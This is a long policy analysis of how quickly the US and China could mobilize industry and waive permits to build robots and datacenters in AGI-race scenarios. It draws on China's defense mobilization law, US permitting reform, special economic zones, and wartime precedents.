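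Shipyards, by contrast, have years of orders to fill. Xinhua's *China's shipbuilding sector maintains global lead in 2025* (2026) puts their backlog at 274 million deadweight tons at the end of 2025. That is about five years of work at that year's rate. A sudden naval program would have to displace merchant orders, which China could do more easily than most governments because the state owns the yards that build both kinds of ship. Barwick and colleagues found some evidence, from limited data, that the commercial subsidies had already helped military shipbuilding, which rose severalfold over the same period. Warships also need weapons, radars and specialized engines, so extra dock space would speed up the hulls more than the finished ships.

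Spare capacity doesn't last indefinitely either. Many of the yards that produced the 2011 shipbuilding peak closed or stood idle for years, and their workers found other jobs. If the anti-involution campaign succeeds, China will have fewer idle plants to convert by the time superintelligence arrives in the scenarios.

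## China's mobilization law and the bodies that would carry it out

China's loss-making car companies would probably take orders for robots willingly. If other companies refused, Beijing could turn to the National Defense Mobilization Law, which took effect in July 2010. A revised version replaced it on 1 October 2026. Once the country's leaders declare a mobilization, officials can use the law to make factories produce military goods and to take over private equipment and buildings. China has never declared a national mobilization under either version, so nobody knows how quickly these powers would raise output.

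### What the 2010 law provided

Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) gives the opening articles in English. Under Article 8, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides on a national or regional mobilization, and the president then issues the decree. The law allows this when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, so the country doesn't have to be at war.

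The proposal comes from the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If a direct threat calls for immediate action, Article 9 lets these two bodies start mobilizing while they report to the Standing Committee, without waiting for its decision. Under the law, then, the decision to mobilize could take a day.

Chaozhou Municipal Government's *中华人民共和国国防动员法*, the Chinese text of the mobilization law, gives some companies duties in peacetime. Officials assign them to convert to military production or expand it. Article 39 requires these companies to store the equipment, materials and parts they would need, train a technical team and prepare a plan. After a mobilization decision, Article 41 requires them to deliver military orders on time and their suppliers to serve them first. The state compensates the companies for direct economic losses.

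"Military goods" include specialized production equipment, so robots for an arms plant would qualify. Robots for a general industrial expansion might not.

Under Article 54, governments at county level and above can also requisition facilities, equipment, premises and other goods if reserves can't meet the need in time. Homes, household necessities and the essential supplies of welfare institutions are exempt, but factories are not. The government must give the owner a receipt, return the property after use and pay for damage or direct losses.

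Article 63 adds control over whole sectors, including finance, transport, telecommunications, energy and trade. Manufacturing is not on the list, though a final clause allows any other necessary special measures. A company that refuses or deliberately delays a military order first gets a deadline to comply. If it misses the deadline, the government can force it to comply and fine it, but the law doesn't specify the size of the fine.

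The powers over workers are less clear. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe "defense service", but the law defines this as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and keeping order. Sending ordinary workers to a robot factory would stretch that definition. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne (2024) reports that some Chinese academics read the state's powers much more broadly, arguing that it can requisition labor and even goods not yet made.

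### The 2026 revision

The Standing Committee adopted the revised law on 28 August 2026. The law defines mobilization as a response to threats to China's "development interests" as well as its sovereignty and security, according to *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (China Daily, 2026). Those words were already in Article 47 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020), so the revision partly aligns the two laws.

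This change matters most for the AGI scenarios, because in both endings of *AI 2027* China opens its zones before anyone attacks it. Beijing could plausibly describe an American lead in superintelligence, or a cutoff of advanced chips, as a threat to its development interests. Under the old wording, Beijing would have had to argue that the country's security was at stake, though that would not have been hard either.

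The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) also concludes that China could now mobilize short of war. It bases this partly on the phrase "direct threat", which was already in Article 9 of the 2010 law. Its other main finding is better supported: the revised law lets the government expropriate private property, which implies more permanent control than requisition. The April draft, published in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), provided only for requisition, so the legislature added this power late.

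Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) lists other additions concerning technology: a system for supplying data to mobilization planners, security assessments of military supply chains and a new article on emerging fields. The revision also requires special measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely, though a company would have little chance of enforcing that limit.

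Hoffman notes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the draft extended the reserve requirement to data and software. She argues that the state can therefore mobilize models such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The law would give Beijing a basis for consolidating its AI companies, which *AI 2027* predicted but Beijing has not done.

An unnamed Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times (2026) that the revision prepares for Xi Jinping's "historic mission of national unification". In Onlinekhabar's *China's new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*, Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute doesn't see it as a sign of sudden preparation for war, because China has been preparing for more than a decade. On either reading, Beijing wrote the law to supply an army, and using it to build as many robots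 as possible would be new.

### What each government could order without new legislation

| Order to a company | United States | China, after a mobilization decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fill defense orders first | Yes, for products it already supplies | Yes |
| Switch to a new product | Disputed | Yes, if it has an assigned task |
| Let the state use its plant | Perhaps, through an allocation order | Yes, through requisition |
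| Give up its plant | Mainly in war, under laws other than the DPA | Apparently, through expropriation |

The American powers are narrower but easier to start using. The President can issue a priority rating at any time while the DPA is in force. China's leaders must first make a formal mobilization decision, which would alarm other governments and investors, and they might hesitate to do so over a technology race.

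China's legislature and courts would do little to slow mobilization. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes the legislature as a rubber stamp and the judiciary as not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party. The scenarios' claim that law would not delay the decision to mobilize is therefore much more plausible for China than for the United States.

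### Ferries and the Transportation Law

A second statute, the National Defense Transportation Law, passed in 2016 and took effect in January 2017. It requires planners to consider military needs when they build railways, roads, ports, airports and pipelines, and it gives the armed forces priority in using them. Transport companies must also organize units that can move troops and equipment over long distances.

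Thorne found several projects that fit these requirements. Qingdao's port was building a terminal for warships and large roll-on/roll-off ships, which vehicles can drive onto. The terminal would have 100,000 square meters for assembling forces. One state railway company added military platforms to a logistics park in Shanghai, and another agreed to keep a disused line because the army might need it.

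Civilian ferries are the best-known part of this effort. China's navy has too few landing ships to invade Taiwan, so the army has practiced loading civilian vessels. Chinese military researchers have estimated that a large joint operation would take more than 8,000 ship voyages, 3,000 train trips and a million vehicle trips.

The ferry exercises are good evidence that the state can obtain and use civilian equipment. They are weaker evidence about industrial mobilization, because a ferry that carries trucks can already carry many army vehicles, while a car plant needs new tooling before it can make a robot. Cost and paperwork have slowed even the refitting of existing ships.

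### Commissions, offices and the militia

The National Defense Mobilization Commission coordinates the system. The premier heads the commission, with deputies from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, and every level of government down to the county has its own. These commissions draw up plans and assign responsibilities, but they rely on ministries, local governments and the military to do the work.

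For years the military did most of the mobilization work. Xi strengthened central control in 2016 by creating a mobilization department under the Central Military Commission. The department also runs the military districts in each province. Local civilian officials cared more about economic growth and often neglected mobilization. Military coordinators also had trouble getting cooperation from civilian agencies that outranked them.

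Since late 2022 the government has tried to fix this by opening civilian mobilization offices down to the county level. They belong to the local development and reform commissions, which plan the economy, and the commission head often runs the mobilization office too. Many of these offices grew out of civil air defense offices and still share staff with them.

The move gives responsibility for mobilization to officials who already know the local factories and deal with them over land and investment. That should help with conversion more than anything a military district could do. But Thorne found that the authorities were still struggling to make the new arrangement work in early 2024. The 2026 revision adds another layer by placing the whole system under the Party's Central Committee.

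China prepares for mobilization partly through military-civil fusion, a national strategy of developing civilian industry so that the armed forces can draw on it. Large state-owned companies and industrial parks host "economic mobilization centers", which keep spare production capacity and stocks of components and half-finished goods. Beijing's city government has set up similar centers in private firms that make equipment and medicines. If these stocks are real, they would reduce delays in the first weeks of a mobilization, when converted plants are usually waiting for parts.

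The militia is a part-time force whose members keep their civilian jobs. It had eight million members in 2010, and reforms since 2016 have aimed to reduce that number. Newer units recruit specialists in drones, robotics, cybersecurity and AI from technology companies. This could hurt a production drive by taking engineers away from factories. Companies already complain that training disrupts their work, and some have filled their units with sales staff so that their engineers can keep working.

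### From Beijing to a factory

Thorne sets out how the armed forces would obtain civilian resources in a war. For a factory with equipment that the army wanted, the main steps would be:

1. The State Council and the Central Military Commission propose a mobilization, the Standing Committee approves it and the president issues the decree.
2. A military unit sends a request up to its theater command, which controls all the forces in one region.
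3. The theater's mobilization bureau combines the requests, checks them against records of local resources and passes a plan to the provincial military district.
4. The provincial mobilization commission approves the plan and divides the work among government offices.
5. The local government serves the order on the factory, records what it takes and issues a receipt.

Requests that cover several regions or industries go first to the national commission and the Central Military Commission's mobilization department. A request for robots would probably take this route, because their motors, gears and chips come from different provinces. A company with an assigned production task would then receive a military contract instead of a requisition order, and ministries would coordinate its suppliers.

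This process suits an army that needs 200 trucks within days, because the unit knows what it lacks and can send its request to an office that knows who owns trucks. The zones in *AI 2027* start instead with a national target, which someone must break down into orders for thousands of parts. American officials took until the end of 1942 to find a workable way of doing that for just three metals. AI planners could do the arithmetic far faster, but they would need accurate data on what each factory can make.

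### Surveys and complaints

China collects that data through surveys of its "national defense potential". Government offices gather information from companies and local agencies every year, with monthly and special surveys in between. A 2021 index covers more than 4,000 types of resource, from food and construction machinery to AI technology and overseas ports. During a January 2023 exercise in Ningxia, a region in the northwest, commanders used a system called the "Operations Brain" to consult some of these records in the field.

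As recently as 2022, Chinese military writers complained that poorly qualified staff collected the data, that officials treated the survey as a formality and that some organizations hid resources to protect their own interests. Much of the work was filling in forms by hand, and computer systems in different places used incompatible standards. As a result, forces often received something other than what they had requested.

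The military introduced annual audits in 2018 and new survey rules in 2021. The next audit reported that the data had gone from "rough, few, and biased" to "precise, complete, and high[-quality]". The officials responsible for the reforms had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The complaints may be slanted too, since the people who made them often wanted more money or authority, but they come from many places and agree on the main problems.

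Weak incentives are another common complaint. In 2021 two writers at the Army Command College argued that the law left the requisition process vague, and called for better rewards for companies that helped and firmer penalties for those that obstructed. Officials and owners also disagree about how compensation should work. It is also unclear who is in charge. At a National Defense University forum in March 2024, participants were still unhappy about who was responsible for building military requirements into roads, bridges and ports.

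China accounts for about 70% of the world's drone production, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology recently estimated that the industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs. Domino Theory, citing an article from a Beijing defense think tank, attributes the gap mostly to the difficulty of getting civilian firms to support the military. If that is right, the state could direct only part of China's civilian capacity in the first months, even in an industry that China dominates.

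Thorne judges that China's leaders have moderate and growing confidence in the system. Xi said in 2016 that the country could "rapidly mobilize". Outsiders find his claim hard to check. In *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to order a classified assessment of whether American intelligence could detect factories shifting from civilian to military production.

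Some analysts cited by Thorne think Beijing would declare a general mobilization three or four months before invading Taiwan, if not earlier. *AI 2027* allows about the same time for its zones to start producing, but the analysts' estimate is for preparing an invasion, not for raising factory output.

The closest thing to a test was the Covid epidemic, when companies across China switched to making masks and Shanghai firms supplied disinfecting and delivery robots. There was no national mobilization decree, and buyers were paying high prices. Chinese solar and battery makers also expanded without a decree. In a race to build robots, Beijing would probably try the same methods first, using orders, cheap credit and pressure on state-owned companies. It would need the mobilization law mainly for companies that would lose from the effort, such as a profitable exporter told to give up its motors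 and chips to a robot maker.

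## Permitting waivers and special economic zones: law and results

A company with an order for robots still needs permission to build the factory. In *AI 2027*, both governments open zones free of the usual bureaucratic restrictions, and within about three months the zones are making robots and machinery. In practice, waivers have sometimes saved months or years. But the fastest projects reused existing buildings or equipment, and even Shenzhen, the most successful zone, took years to become a large producer.

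### What a large American project needs

The times for power lines and grid connections come from *Build AI in America* (2025), a report in which Anthropic argued for faster approvals. The company has an interest in faster approvals because it needs datacenters.

| Approval | Who decides | Typical time | What a President can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | The agency that approves, funds or leases land to the project | About 2 years for a full study | Shorten it sharply |
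| Air permit for a large polluter | Usually the state | 12–18 months | Relax the federal rules behind it |
| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers | About 2 months under a general permit, often a year or more otherwise | Speed it up |
| Zoning | City or county | Months to several years | Nothing on private land |
| Long-distance power line | Mainly state commissions | More than 10 years, including construction | Little directly; a federal commission can overrule states in some cases |
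| Grid connection for a power plant | Utility or grid operator | 4–6 years | Press for a change in the order of the queue |

The federal review comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. It applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make. A company that builds on its own land with its own money may need no federal review, in which case waiving NEPA would save it no time.

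Grid connections take time partly because engineers have to work out how each new plant or large customer would affect the network, and then the utility has to build the substation and lines. In 2024, the utility serving northern Virginia's datacenters warned that the largest new ones might wait up to seven years. A government could move a robot factory to the front of the queue, but the engineers and the utility would still have to do this work, and transformers and circuit breakers can take three years to arrive.

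Converting an existing plant avoids much of this. A working car plant already has zoning approval, a grid connection and usually an air permit, though a new paint shop or furnace might require changing that permit. A permitting waiver would therefore help greenfield plants a lot but do little for the robot factories in *AI 2027* that start as car plants.

Even for a new site, waivers can save only the time that approvals take. Anthropic expects construction of a gigawatt-scale datacenter to take up to two years after approval. If approvals also take two years, abolishing them all would make the project twice as fast. To make it five times as fast, builders would also have to cut construction from two years to under ten months.

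In China, construction permits typically take three to six months, according to the same report. A Chinese zone that abolished them would save at most half a year. Waiving permits would therefore help the United States more than China and might narrow the gap between them.

### What a President can suspend

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That April the Interior Department used the declaration to limit environmental reviews of energy and mining projects on federal land to 14 days for a short review and about 28 days for a full one. It approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah in 11 days. The owner broke ground about six months later.

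The Velvet-Wood case in Utah suggests that much of the usual delay in a federal review comes from priorities and fear of lawsuits, since ordinary staff finished this one in 11 days. AI could write the documents for bigger projects just as quickly. But Velvet-Wood was a mine that had produced before, and a fast review of a large new plant would probably miss more.

The President has less power over pollution permits. Under the Clean Air Act, he can exempt plants from limits on toxic pollutants for up to two years at a time if the technology to meet them isn't available and national security requires it. Trump exempted dozens of coal plants in 2025. The exemption doesn't replace a construction permit, which normally comes from the state. In an emergency, the Energy Department can order utilities to make temporary connections, but it has mostly used this power to keep old power plants from closing.

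Courts have removed some obstacles without any waiver. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed the range of wetlands and streams that the Clean Water Act protects. Since then, dozens of datacenter projects have avoided slow federal permits (Willson, 2026, *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*). In May 2025 the Court ruled that judges must defer heavily to agencies on how much an environmental review should cover. The case concerned a railway in Utah whose review ran to more than 3,600 pages.

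Federal agencies went further in 2026. Over the summer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted off-grid power plants that serve datacenters from some acid-rain rules. On 2 December it issued a rule that sharply limits how far states can use the Clean Water Act to hold up pipelines, mines and other energy projects, according to Portuondo (2026), *Trump signs permitting bill into law*.

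The President still cannot override local zoning on private land, and that zoning can change after a project has started. In November 2026, voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned datacenters using more than 25 megawatts, although the city had already approved one of 250 megawatts. The developer has sued, arguing that its existing permits protect it (Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

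### The permitting law of December 2026

The day after the EPA issued its water rule, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, had called the bill the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permitting in modern American history.

The law does most to reduce the risk from lawsuits. Opponents of a project used to have up to six years to challenge its environmental review, and a court that found a flaw could cancel the approval and stop construction. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out the new rules:

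- Opponents have 150 days to sue.
- Only people who commented on the project during the public comment period can sue.
- A court can send a flawed review back to the agency for correction but can't cancel the approval.

The law also sets deadlines of one year for short environmental reviews and two years for full ones, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). Congress had already set those limits in 2023. Even if agencies meet them, a full review could take eight times as long as *AI 2027* allows between announcing the zones and running them.

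Power lines may benefit most. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could previously overrule states only on lines inside designated corridors, and the law extends that authority to other interstate lines. According to Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026), regional grid operators must also plan new lines and power plant connections together at least every two years. This should eventually shorten the connection queue, but the operators must first write the new procedures and then build the lines.

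Datacenters will gain less from the law than the debate over the bill suggested. Most are on private land, so their developers need approval mainly from states and cities (Liu, Thornton and Stock, *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, 2026). The law could make datacenters on public land harder to stop, according to *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). During the Senate debate, Oregon's two senators pushed for an amendment to ban datacenters on public land (MPR News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026).

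The bill's history is a useful test of how quickly Congress can change permitting law. Senators had been negotiating for years, and the House had passed a narrower bill in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025)), before senators announced their deal on 30 September. Trump signed the bill nine weeks later, and agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Congress could presumably move faster if it feared losing an AI race, but even the last steps of this reform, from the deal to the new procedures, will take about eight months.

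Part of the negotiation was about stopping presidents from using permits to block projects they dislike. *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill* (Daly, 2026) reports that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wanted to know how the bill would keep the Trump administration from blocking wind and solar power. A company deciding whether to build in a zone would have a similar worry, because if its right to build depended on the President's favor, it could lose that right as quickly as it gained it.

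### Do waivers speed up building?

Germany's first liquefied gas terminal is among the best cases for waivers. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and within days the German government decided to build terminals so it could replace Russian gas. In May, parliament passed a law that let officials skip environmental impact assessments for them and limited legal challenges. The terminal at Wilhelmshaven opened in December, about ten months after the decision. A terminal on land usually takes several years.

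The speed also depended on the design. Germany rented an existing ship to turn the liquid back into gas, and contractors had to adapt a jetty and lay about 26 kilometers of pipeline. The waiver may have saved years of waiting for permission to operate the ship, but Germany would still have faced years of construction if it had not had the ship.

Tesla's car plant near Berlin gives a rough idea of how long permits can delay a factory. The state of Brandenburg let Tesla build under provisional permits while it considered the full application. Tesla planned to start production in July 2021 but opened in March 2022, soon after it got final approval. Permits probably added at most eight months, because Tesla had also changed its plans. Even without the delay, the plant would have taken well over a year to build.

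The broadest American waiver had less impressive results. In 2005 Congress let the Homeland Security secretary waive any law that would slow construction of barriers on the Mexican border, and limited lawsuits to constitutional claims. The first Trump administration used this power repeatedly and completed about 458 miles of barrier in four years, most of it replacing older fences. Work went faster in Arizona, where the government owned much of the land, than in Texas, where it had to buy land or take owners to court. Congress had also refused much of the money, so the waiver alone didn't determine the pace. Still, the case shows that Congress can let an official suspend dozens of laws at once for a purpose Congress considers urgent, and that landowners keep their constitutional right to compensation.

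In these cases, waivers helped most when permission was the only thing still holding up a project. They couldn't help the Army's shell plant at Mesquite, which lacked working machines.

### Colossus

*AI 2027* cites the Colossus datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee, as its example of very fast construction. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built it to train its models, using an empty factory where Electrolux had made ovens. The building covered about 785,000 square feet in an industrial area with gas and power lines nearby. The project became public in June 2024, and by early September xAI had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there. The company says construction took 122 days in total.

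Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an October 2024 podcast interview that a computer of this size would normally take three years to plan and another year to install and get working. xAI went from the first delivery of equipment to the first training run in 19 days. The whole project took about a twelfth of the four years Huang described. Huang was praising one of his largest customers, and his estimate includes planning and design that xAI could partly skip by using an existing building and Nvidia's standard equipment.

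Electricity was harder to get. The site's original grid connection supplied only about 8 megawatts, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, didn't approve the 150 megawatts xAI wanted until November 2024. So xAI rented trailer-mounted gas turbines. By the spring of 2025 it had as many as 35 on the site, with a total capacity of around 420 megawatts.

None of these turbines had an air permit at first. The county health department accepted that they were temporary, and local rules allowed temporary turbines to run for up to a year without a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP in the dispute, argued that the turbines together were a major source of pollution and had needed a federal permit from the start. People living nearby, in mostly Black neighborhoods with high rates of asthma, complained that nobody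 had asked them.

xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, and the county granted one for 15 turbines that July. In January 2026, the EPA issued a rule under which large turbines need permits even when they are portable. By then the datacenter had been running for more than a year. xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis datacenter across the state line in Mississippi, where the same dispute began again.

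The permit took about six months, longer than the original construction. If xAI had waited for it, Colossus would probably have taken at least twice as long to reach full power. Going without the permit did save time in this case, but xAI relied on a disputed exemption to do so, and people nearby were exposed to the exhaust.

Colossus is weaker evidence about factories. Nvidia's suppliers had made the chips in Asia over the previous months, so the 122 days measure how fast xAI could install finished products. The site's turbines came from a rental fleet that could not have supplied hundreds of sites at once. The closest equivalent for robots would be a company that already had all its machine tools and parts in a warehouse and only had to set them up in an empty car plant. Given that head start, three or four months looks realistic.

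### Datacenters on federal land

In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites for large AI datacenters. He wanted construction to start within a year and the datacenters to be running by the end of 2027. Companies would lease the land and pay for everything they built. Leasing federal land avoids local zoning, which is why Anthropic recommends it. But it usually triggers a NEPA review that a private site might not need.

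In July 2025 Trump replaced Biden's order with one that directed agencies to exempt more datacenter work from detailed review and to offer federal land to projects, generally those using more than 100 megawatts. The next day the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a history of nuclear work and already have roads and power lines.

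The Energy Department had hoped construction on the federal sites would begin by the end of 2025, but at that point it was still seeking or considering proposals from developers. A private project for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, moved much faster. Crusoe, a datacenter builder, broke ground there in June 2024, and the first buildings were in use by September 2025. Both administrations wanted the federal sites, and neither faced much resistance to them in Congress. The delay came mostly from choosing companies, agreeing on leases and arranging power.

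*AI 2027* describes a Chinese version of this idea, the Tianwan zone, and adds secure offices and housing for the researchers. The zone's location beside a nuclear plant would reduce the need for new long-distance power lines, but the plant's existing customers would have to get their electricity elsewhere.

### Shenzhen and Xiong'an

China approved its first special economic zones in August 1980, and Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong, became by far the most successful. Foreign companies there paid lower taxes, imported equipment duty-free and could hire and fire workers more freely than anywhere else in China. The surrounding county had about 300,000 people, most of them in farming or fishing.

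Official figures put Shenzhen's GDP at 0.27 billion yuan in 1980, 3.9 billion in 1985 and 17 billion in 1990. In nominal terms, it doubled about every 16 months in the first five years and every 28 months in the next five. In its slowdown ending, *AI 2027* sets a robot target that, broadly counted, requires output to double every 1.6 months, ten times as fast as Shenzhen's GDP did from 1980 to 1985.

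Builders in Shenzhen moved faster than manufacturers. In 1984 the crew of one skyscraper there became famous for adding a floor every three days. Much of the early growth came from construction and trade, and by 1985 critics in China and Hong Kong complained that the zone imported more than it exported. Export industry became the main source of growth in the second half of the decade, as Hong Kong companies moved their factories across the border to escape rising wages. Large-scale manufacturing therefore took about five to ten years from the decision, and Shenzhen had the advantage of bordering Hong Kong, a rich industrial city.

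Xiong'an, about 100 kilometers southwest of Beijing, had even stronger political support. Xi Jinping's government announced it in April 2017 as a project of national importance for "a thousand years". Planners spent most of the first two years on the master plan. By early 2024 the state and its companies had invested more than 670 billion yuan there and put up thousands of buildings, but few large employers had moved in.

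Xiong'an's main purpose is to relieve Beijing by taking some of its offices, universities and hospitals, and the government restricted ordinary industry there, so it isn't a fair test of how fast China can build factories. It shows that money and the leader's personal backing can produce buildings much sooner than they can produce a working economy.

### Do zones outgrow their surroundings?

Governments often put zones in places that were likely to do well anyway, such as ports, so a simple comparison exaggerates what the zones achieved. Economists have tried several ways to correct for this.

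Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti (2016) followed 276 Chinese cities from 1988 to 2010 and compared those that got a national zone with those that didn't have one yet. A zone raised a city's GDP by about 20%. They found a similar effect in inland provinces, where the government had given zones to provincial capitals for administrative reasons instead of picking the most promising cities. Most of the gain came from investment in buildings and machinery.

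Yi Lu, Jin Wang and Lianming Zhu (2019) studied much smaller areas over shorter periods, using China's economic censuses to compare villages inside new zones with similar villages outside them. About two years after a zone opened, output inside was roughly 50% higher than it would otherwise have been, largely because new firms had arrived. At that rate, output would double in a little over three years. This is good evidence that zones can attract industry quickly by peacetime standards. Some of those firms might have opened elsewhere in China, though, and relocating a factory doesn't increase the number of robots a country can make.

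The record outside China is less encouraging. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong (2019) studied 346 zones in 22 emerging economies, using satellite images of lights at night to estimate growth. They found that fast growth was hard to sustain and that many zones did no better than the economy around them. Size and closeness to a large city helped, while the effect of tax breaks varied from country to country. Night lights are a crude measure, since a factory that doubles its output in the same building may look no brighter.

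These studies mostly cover poorer countries where ordinary rules and infrastructure were bad, so a zone could offer a large improvement. An American zone would start with good roads and courts but have more permit requirements to remove, and none of the studies can show how much removing them would help.

Most successful zones took years to develop because investors waited to see whether the government would keep its promises, and suppliers and workers came only after the first factories had opened. Suzhou Industrial Park, which Singapore and China founded in 1994, lost money for its first several years, partly because the city was promoting a rival park. In an AGI race, governments could order companies to move in, so investors' doubts would matter less. Workers would still have to move there, and suppliers would have to open plants nearby or ship parts in.

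### Proposals for American zones

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed "AI economic zones", in which states and the federal government would agree on faster permits for datacenters and power plants. Policy researchers Tim Fist and Arnab Datta suggested "special compute zones", each with room for several gigawatts of computing power. Trump has promised since 2023 to build ten new "freedom cities" on federal land, and some supporters want them to have their own rules for industries such as drugs and nuclear reactors.

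All of these would let a company deal with a single authority. Anthropic recommends a "programmatic" review, in which the government studies the effects of datacenters in general and individual projects rely on the results. An agency could do this before anyone had chosen a site, so the review would no longer hold up the first project. Companies in a zone could share one large power connection, and the government could put the zone far from people who would object to the noise and pollution.

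Zones on remote federal land would suit datacenters much better than factories. A finished datacenter needs few workers, while a robot factory needs thousands, plus roads, housing and frequent deliveries of parts. Ford had trouble finding workers for Willow Run even though it was within reach of Detroit, and hiring would be harder in an empty stretch of Nevada. Zones near cities would face the zoning laws and objections from neighbors that federal land was supposed to avoid.

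Critics also cite Memphis as a warning of what happens when a government puts speed ahead of air quality. Supporters can reply that xAI used old loopholes, and that a well-planned zone would have had clean power ready. That reply is fair, but planning a zone that well takes more time than the scenarios allow.

A later President can also replace zones created by order. Biden's plan for federal sites lasted six months before Trump replaced it. A law would be more durable, and without one a President couldn't waive state air permits, local taxes or labor law inside the zone. The United Kingdom has gone furthest with the idea among Western countries. It announced "AI growth zones" in January 2025, but a year later the first, at Culham near Oxford, had no working datacenter.

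### Could zones produce in three months?

| Project | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Start of work, 2024 | 100,000 chips running | 4 months |
| Wilhelmshaven gas terminal | Government decision, February 2022 | Opening | 10 months |
| Abilene datacenter | Groundbreaking, June 2024 | First buildings in use | 15 months |
| Tesla, Shanghai | Agreement with the city, July 2018 | First cars delivered | 17 months |
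| Shenzhen | Approval of the zone, August 1980 | Large export industry | 5–10 years |

None of these projects matched the three-month timeline in *AI 2027*, and of the two that came closest, one relied on an empty factory and the other on a rented ship. Only Tesla's plant and Shenzhen involved new manufacturing. The scenario has two advantages that none of these projects had: superintelligent AIs do the planning, and robot makers already have large factories when the zones open.

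Those factories suggest that a government could draw a zone's boundary around car and robot plants that were already running and count their output from the first day. Converting those plants might add more output within a few months, as it did when General Motors made ventilators. The waivers would contribute little at that stage, since the plants would already have most of their permits. They would matter more from the second year, when further growth would depend on building new factories and power plants from scratch.

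## Political evidence: would an AI shock produce agreement to mobilize?

Leaders must be willing to order waivers and zones. In a democracy, public opinion can hold up such orders for years, but the AGI scenarios allow only months. People usually reply that one frightening demonstration of AI would unite a divided government, as Pearl Harbor did in 1941.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects leading scientists, executives and officials to gradually come to believe that superintelligence is near, partly because of the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI. These might show AI helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems on its own. Proof that Chinese spies had infiltrated the American labs could have a similar effect.

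Mark Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, draws a gloomier lesson from Pearl Harbor. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) describes both that attack and September 11 as failures of imagination, because the government had enough information beforehand and didn't act on it. He fears that once AGI exists, events will move too fast for any government to control.

### American opinion before Pearl Harbor

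The day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress declared war on Japan with one dissenting vote. A Gallup poll found that 97% of respondents approved of the declaration. Ten days after the declaration, Roosevelt signed the First War Powers Act, which let him reorganize agencies and skip normal contracting rules. Agreement formed faster than in any other American case.

But Congress had been voting on rearmament for 18 months by then. In May 1940, as German armies overran France, Gallup found 93% of Americans against declaring war on Germany. The share who would help Britain even at the risk of war rose from about a third that spring to 60% by the end of the year. Votes in the House of Representatives show what people would and wouldn't accept:

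| Date of House vote | Measure | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | A navy large enough for two oceans | 316–0 |
| September 1940 | First peacetime draft | 232–124 |
| February 1941 | Lend-Lease aid to Britain | 260–165 |
| August 1941 | Longer service for draftees | 203–202 |
| November 1941 | Armed merchant ships allowed into war zones | 212–194 |
| December 1941 | War with Japan | 388–1 |

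Congress agreed to build more warships when France fell in June 1940, long before it agreed to go to war. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the special economic zones open before any attack, so June 1940 is a better precedent than December 1941. That precedent is fairly encouraging, but Americans could follow the fall of France in newspapers and newsreels, and few people doubted that more ships were a sensible response. An AI shock might be less visible, and the right response less obvious.

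An actual attack didn't always produce unity either. On 31 October 1941 a German submarine sank the American destroyer *Reuben James*, killing about 100 sailors. The November vote on merchant ships, two weeks later, was still narrow.

### Two years of doubt about the bomb

The atomic bomb project resembles the AI case more closely, because at first the only evidence of the threat was scientists' calculations. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted it, later thought that slow and short-sighted officials had delayed the project by at least a year. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, locked the favorable British report in his safe without showing it to the other members.

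The delay ended gradually, not because of a single demonstration. Experimental results accumulated, British physicists lobbied their American colleagues, and by the autumn of 1941 the evidence and lobbying had convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office. Bush took the case to Roosevelt on 9 October and announced an all-out effort to his staff on 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor. The Army took over the following summer, and the project got the highest priority rating for materials only in September 1942, almost three years after the letter.

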